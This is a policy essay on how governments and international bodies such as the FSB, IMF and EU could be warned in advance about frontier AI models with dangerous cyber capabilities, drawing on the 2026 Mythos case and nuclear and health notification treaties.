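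The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, criticized the White House's unpublished testing framework. So did *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner.

De Mooy sensibly proposes classifying specific technical findings but not "the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself". The public would get yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Congress would receive an unclassified summary, and officials would have to promptly announce any restriction and give their reasons. If they failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and after repeated failures the arrangement could go back to lawmakers for renewal.

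If the public learned during a review that officials had already spent 25 days examining an unreleased model, rivals and spies could guess that it was unusually capable. Disclosing each review only after the model's release would avoid most of this risk.

New York offers less. From 2028, its AI office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. Because there are only a handful of large developers, the office will have to choose between figures too general to reveal much and details that let readers guess the company. Bot Mutiny also notes that members of the public can report incidents but cannot sue under the law.

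A time limit on secrecy would be better than permanent secrecy. Google's security team Project Zero normally publishes a flaw after 90 days if the maker hasn't fixed it, which puts pressure on slow companies. Warnings about models could similarly become public 90 days after general release, without the details that would still help attackers, unless an official gave written reasons for waiting longer. Old hospital equipment and power stations would sometimes justify an extension.

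The published version should include the dates when each authority received the warning and when it told anyone else. By then, those dates would be almost useless to an attacker, and they would show whether the developer or the government had caused a delay.

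## Warning countries where no frontier developer is based

Banks in Frankfurt, Mumbai and Toronto run much the same operating systems and browsers as banks in New York. But when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, no law entitled their supervisors to be told in advance what the model could do. Most countries are in this position, because nearly all leading developers are based in the United States or China.

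### What foreign officials asked for

A week after the announcement, finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Most had expected to discuss the conflict in the Middle East, but Mythos dominated their talks, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported officials' concern that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to the model. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, said the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would share what it had "so that everybody is working with the right information".

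Some countries wanted access to the model itself, which a duty to warn would not have given them. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said all institutions should have access, to keep competition fair and reduce the risk of misuse. India's central bank consulted foreign regulators and considered approaching Anthropic directly. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's main instant payment system, sought early access together with a few banks. Retail Banker International reported that this was difficult to arrange because Anthropic kept the model on tightly controlled servers in the United States, and Indian banks might not be able to test it there with local data.

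Canada's bank regulator acted quickly, although no public source shows that Anthropic had warned it. *Canada Regulator Warns Banks About Cyber Risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (Balu, 2026) reported that the regulator emailed technology, security and risk chiefs at banks and insurers in April. The email said that models like Mythos left much less time to deal with flaws, and it suggested ways to work faster. The public learned of the email in July, after Reuters obtained it through an access-to-information request.

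### Which briefings took place

The European Commission did get briefings. But by early May, talks between its AI Office and Anthropic had not led to access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament that month, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI then offered the Commission access to its own new model and began contacting EU governments. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that at the end of May, Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco to ask for access to Mythos.

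On 1 June, a Commission spokesman confirmed "several productive meetings" with Anthropic, according to Reuters (2026). ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that the meetings covered the model's abilities, what those abilities meant for the EU's cybersecurity, and the company's plans for Project Glasswing. The same day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join Glasswing.

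Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements. In mid-June, *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, already counted ENISA among the model's users. But the Commission did not confirm access until 10 September, and that access was to the successor model, Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) noted that selected partners had received Mythos 5 three months earlier.

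Meanwhile, the US government had shown that it could easily cut off foreign users. When it eased its June export controls, it let some American organisations regain access to Mythos 5 first, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). Foreign users waited only a few days longer, but foreign banks could do nothing to shorten the delay. It is unclear whether the controls also delayed ENISA.

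There is also no public confirmation that the FSB received its briefing. In May, Anthropic agreed to a request from the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, to brief finance ministries and central banks on the weaknesses Mythos had found, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws*. An FSB spokesperson welcomed "engagement with Anthropic and other firms", Reuters reported. The FSB's account of its 1 June meeting in London mentions a discussion of frontier models but not Anthropic.

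The FSB's later work dealt mostly with other matters. In his August letter to the G20, Bailey called for safe model release "on a global basis", according to Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026). In October the FSB delivered its final guidance on how financial firms adopt AI, according to Basar's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026). Neither the letter nor the guidance created a procedure for passing on a warning about the next model.

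The delays may have done less harm than European politicians feared. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament in May that companies were patching their own flaws with less sophisticated models. By June, Reuters wrote that fears of attackers using Mythos seemed overstated. But the supervisors who waited could not have known this in April, and a later model could be more dangerous.

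### Making notice a condition of selling

A country can require developers to give notice before selling AI there. This is the only one of the three legal routes that a government can take alone. The EU has gone furthest by requiring developers to notify the Commission about very large models, so its experience shows how far such a law can reach.

The AI Act's duties fall on the provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A provider does this when it first supplies the model for use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) describes the Act as covering any model made available to users in the EU. A California company that sells its model to one German bank is therefore covered.

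If the company blocks all European users, it probably does not have to notify the Commission. The Act does cover some providers outside the EU when people in the EU use their AI systems' output. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* says it is unclear whether this would include a model that its developer had blocked in the EU but that someone used to hack European computers. Even if it did, the developer might not have to notify the Commission, because the rule on output refers to AI systems, while the duty to notify applies to models on the market. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026) said in September that the boundary between intended and incidental use in the EU was still uncertain.

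A restricted release is harder to classify. CMS thinks Anthropic could probably have relied on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS doubts that Glasswing counts as such testing. That seems right for a partner examining a copy of its code in a laboratory, but is less convincing for a European bank that pays to use the model on live systems its customers depend on.

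Other companies can also bring a model into Europe by building it into their own products. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, the original developer remains responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025).

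The main weakness of this route is that the models regulators most need to know about are the ones developers are least likely to sell widely. In May 2026, Mythos Preview was available mainly to American companies and government agencies, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). A strict condition could also encourage developers to release their models in a country last. In 2023, Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in 180 countries two months before users in the EU, where Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information about privacy. Delaying a chatbot did little harm, but if a developer holds back a model that can break into payment software, local banks get neither a warning nor access, while criminals elsewhere can still attack them.

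A better law would apply to the company rather than the model, requiring any developer that does substantial business in the country to give notice of a dangerous model when it first releases the model anywhere. Anthropic sold other models in Europe throughout 2026, so such a law could have covered Mythos Preview. The United States might well object to European rules for a release in California, but the law would only require information and would not delay the release.

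The size of the market also matters. In May, a Commission spokesman said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the EU would ensure it got access to Mythos if needed. ENISA had access within six weeks of the powers taking effect. The prospect of fines may have helped, although Anthropic had offered access two months before the powers began. A country with ten million people and few paying customers could not make that threat alone. A group of neighbouring countries could set a joint condition if there were somewhere to send the notices.

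### Relying on the developer's home government

The quickest arrangement to set up would be for a developer to notify its home government, which would then alert other governments through channels it already has. In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that defenders had months rather than years to prepare.

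The G7 is another possible channel. On 17 June, its leaders asked their cyber expert group to share more information about frontier models "as appropriate" (Breeden, 2026). In the same speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued that the effects of new AI capabilities can spread between countries through shared technology, global banks and market infrastructure. These groups would do little for India, Brazil or Nigeria, which belong to neither.

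The home government also has reasons not to warn other countries, most obviously rivalry. The FSB's members include China, as FStech's *Anthropic to brief financial watchdog on AI cyber risks* notes, so a briefing for every member would also inform Beijing and could show its spies which developer's model weights to steal. By the time Anthropic agreed to brief the FSB, the White House had asked it not to distribute Mythos more widely.

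Spying is a less respectable but probably powerful reason not to warn other countries. The NSA tests frontier models and breaks into foreign networks. If a model finds a flaw that the agency is using against a foreign ministry, a warning could lead the ministry to fix it. Officials could say they stayed silent to protect national security, and the country concerned would have no way to check.

These reasons justify withholding some details for a time, but not everything. The United States already has a rule that separates a warning from the secrets behind it. Since 2015 a directive has required its intelligence agencies to warn people, including foreigners, of plans to kill, kidnap or seriously injure them. American officials have said they warned Iran before an Islamic State bombing in January 2024, and Russia before a concert hall attack near Moscow that March. The directive lets agencies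 stay silent if a warning would endanger their sources or operations. An equivalent for AI would have to cover damage to banks and power grids, and its exception should be narrower, because officials could otherwise invoke it for almost any model with cyber capabilities.

Withholding warnings also has disadvantages for the United States. A foreign bank that fails may owe money to American banks. The US government would also like warnings in return, since American banks currently get none before a Chinese company publishes a model's weights.

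### Agreeing on a common duty

States could instead promise to warn one another. The table compares how each route would have worked in some of the cases that matter.

| | Condition of sale | Home government passes warnings on | Common duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, not offered in the country | Only if the law covers releases elsewhere | If Washington chose to | Yes, if the United States had joined |
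| A Chinese model with published weights | Difficult to enforce | If Beijing chose to | Yes, if China had joined |
| A country with a small market | Little leverage | Depends on its alliances | Same rights as other members |
| Time to set up | Perhaps a few years | Could begin at once | Probably the longest |

Governments have agreed on duties of this kind for nuclear accidents and for disease.

| | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | International Health Regulations (2005 version) |
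|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident whose radioactive release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country | An event that meets at least two of four tests: serious, unusual, likely to spread abroad, likely to lead to travel or trade restrictions. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always count |
| Recipient | Countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | World Health Organization (WHO) |
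| Deadline | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | 48 hours to assess the event, then 24 hours to notify |

The nuclear convention was a response to Chernobyl. The Soviet government announced the accident almost three days after the explosion, and only once radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Governments agreed on the convention within five months of the accident, which shows they can act quickly after a disaster.

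The convention's record is hard to judge because serious accidents are rare. In April 2011 South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it before the operator of the damaged Fukushima plant released contaminated water into the sea. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied any accident there. The amounts reaching other countries were harmless, so Russia may have had no duty to report the release, but the case shows how a government can avoid reporting by disputing the facts.

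Europeans at least knew about the ruthenium because their instruments detected it, but foreign regulators have no instrument that can detect a dangerous model inside an American laboratory. A common duty to warn about AI would therefore need another way to reveal withheld warnings, such as protected reports from employees and outside testers.

Similarly, the health regulations already let the WHO act on unofficial reports and ask the government concerned to verify them. At the end of 2019, the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from an online notice by the city's health commission, not from a formal notification by China. The WHO asked China for more information on 1 January. The regulations require a first reply within 24 hours, but China's came on 3 January.

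South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 to the WHO on 24 November 2021, soon after its scientists identified it, and within days many countries banned travellers from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations discourage unnecessary restrictions but can't stop them. If the first government to report a dangerous AI model saw its companies lose foreign customers, other governments would be slower to report theirs. An agreement on AI could discourage members from banning a model merely because it had been reported, though they would surely want to keep the right to ban it on evidence that it was dangerous.

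Both arrangements mostly take effect after something has gone wrong. The 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm are closer in timing, because they apply before a hazardous activity starts. They were drafted by the International Law Commission, a United Nations (UN) body of legal experts. Under the articles, a country must assess any planned activity that could cause significant harm abroad. If it finds such a risk, it must notify the countries likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their reply before authorising the activity. It may withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets.

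For AI, the articles are more useful as a model than as existing law. The UN General Assembly has commended them to governments but never made them a treaty. The International Court of Justice has recognised a duty to notify in some environmental disputes between neighbours, but those cases are very different from AI. The articles also cover only harm from an activity's "physical consequences". They would not cover a theft from a foreign bank, and their coverage of a blackout caused by a criminal using someone else's model would be arguable at best. Six months is also too long, since according to Breeden, open models may lag the most advanced closed ones by only four to eight months.

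A workable agreement could combine parts of all three. It could require notice before release, as the articles do, use a short questionnaire and fixed deadlines like those in the health regulations, and send notice directly to affected countries as well as to an international body. The difficulty would be getting the United States and China to join. In 2025 the United States rejected a set of amendments to the health regulations, partly on grounds of national sovereignty. The best argument for persuading the United States to join is probably that it could receive notice of Chinese models.

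### What a poorer country could do with a warning

In 2016 hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank by sending false payment instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Poorer countries are therefore worth attacking, and their weak security can affect institutions in richer ones. Most poorer countries have no equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute, so they couldn't check whether a developer's warning was correct.

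Countries where no frontier developer is based may not need to confirm the result themselves. If another institute has done so, a supervisor mainly needs the name of the affected software, the date of the patch and a list of precautions to take until then. In a country with 15 banks, the supervisor could telephone all of them in a day.

Patching would be harder because some banks use old or unlicensed software that gets no updates, and a small bank may depend on one contractor who serves half the country. Bangkokbiznews' *Anthropic ย้ำรัฐต้องมีกฎคุมเอไอ หวั่นภัยไซเบอร์กระทบความเชื่อมั่นระบบการเงิน* (2026) reports that, during the IMF and World Bank meetings in October, Anthropic acknowledged that access to defensive tools is unequal. The company called for enforceable rules and closer work with the financial sector over the following 12 months. For the poorest countries, help with installing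 patches would probably be more useful than access to the model.

The FSB could carry warnings to many central banks. It says its members come from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and that its six regional groups reach about 70 more. Roughly half of the world's countries are in neither. The FSB has appointed Ayman Al-Sayari, the governor of the Saudi central bank, to advise on how the groups can contribute more (FSB, 2026). The groups usually meet only once or twice a year, so they would need a list of emergency contacts and a rule on when to use it. The FSB also can't compel a developer to tell it anything.

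The IMF has about 190 members, including most of the countries the FSB does not cover. In May, it warned that AI was already fuelling attacks on financial institutions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*). It also sends experts to help central banks supervise their banks, and it could train staff in advance to handle a warning. It is less suited to sending the warning itself, because its advice usually comes in slow, formal reviews and a government that hopes for a loan may not want to tell the IMF how weak its banks' defences are. It would be sensible for the FSB to send urgent notices and the IMF to help countries prepare for them.

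Neither body deals with hospitals or water companies. Warnings for them could go through the national cyber response teams that about 140 countries have. Many of these teams already exchange alerts through regional networks. The WHO could pass on biological warnings, since it has a contact point in every country bound by its regulations.

### Three proposals from November 2026

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Alerts about incidents would usually come too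 late to serve as early warnings. But the Call does bring two of the most important developers into an arrangement with foreign governments, and its members could agree to share alerts about capabilities too, without negotiating a treaty.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has made the proposal that would cover the most countries. On 23 November he asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Countries with no developer and no G20 seat would have a say in the framework. But a year is very short for a UN negotiation, and the proposal does not itself create a duty to warn anyone.

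Britain's proposed Manchester Compact looks more promising for financial regulators. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would seek the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, from the Prime Minister's Office, lists the disclosure of risks as well as incidents among the compact's subjects, so the compact could cover a dangerous capability before release. The G20 includes the United States and China, and the Financial Stability Board already reports to its finance ministers.

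G20 promises are not legally binding, and a general commitment to disclose risks would change little. British negotiators could ask for more specific terms. Each government with a leading developer would name an office to send warnings abroad and tell the FSB about a dangerous cyber capability no later than the day the first outside partner gets the model. The FSB would pass a short version to its regional groups within 24 hours. If these terms had applied in April, supervisors in India and Germany would have heard about Mythos Preview by the time JPMorgan started using it.
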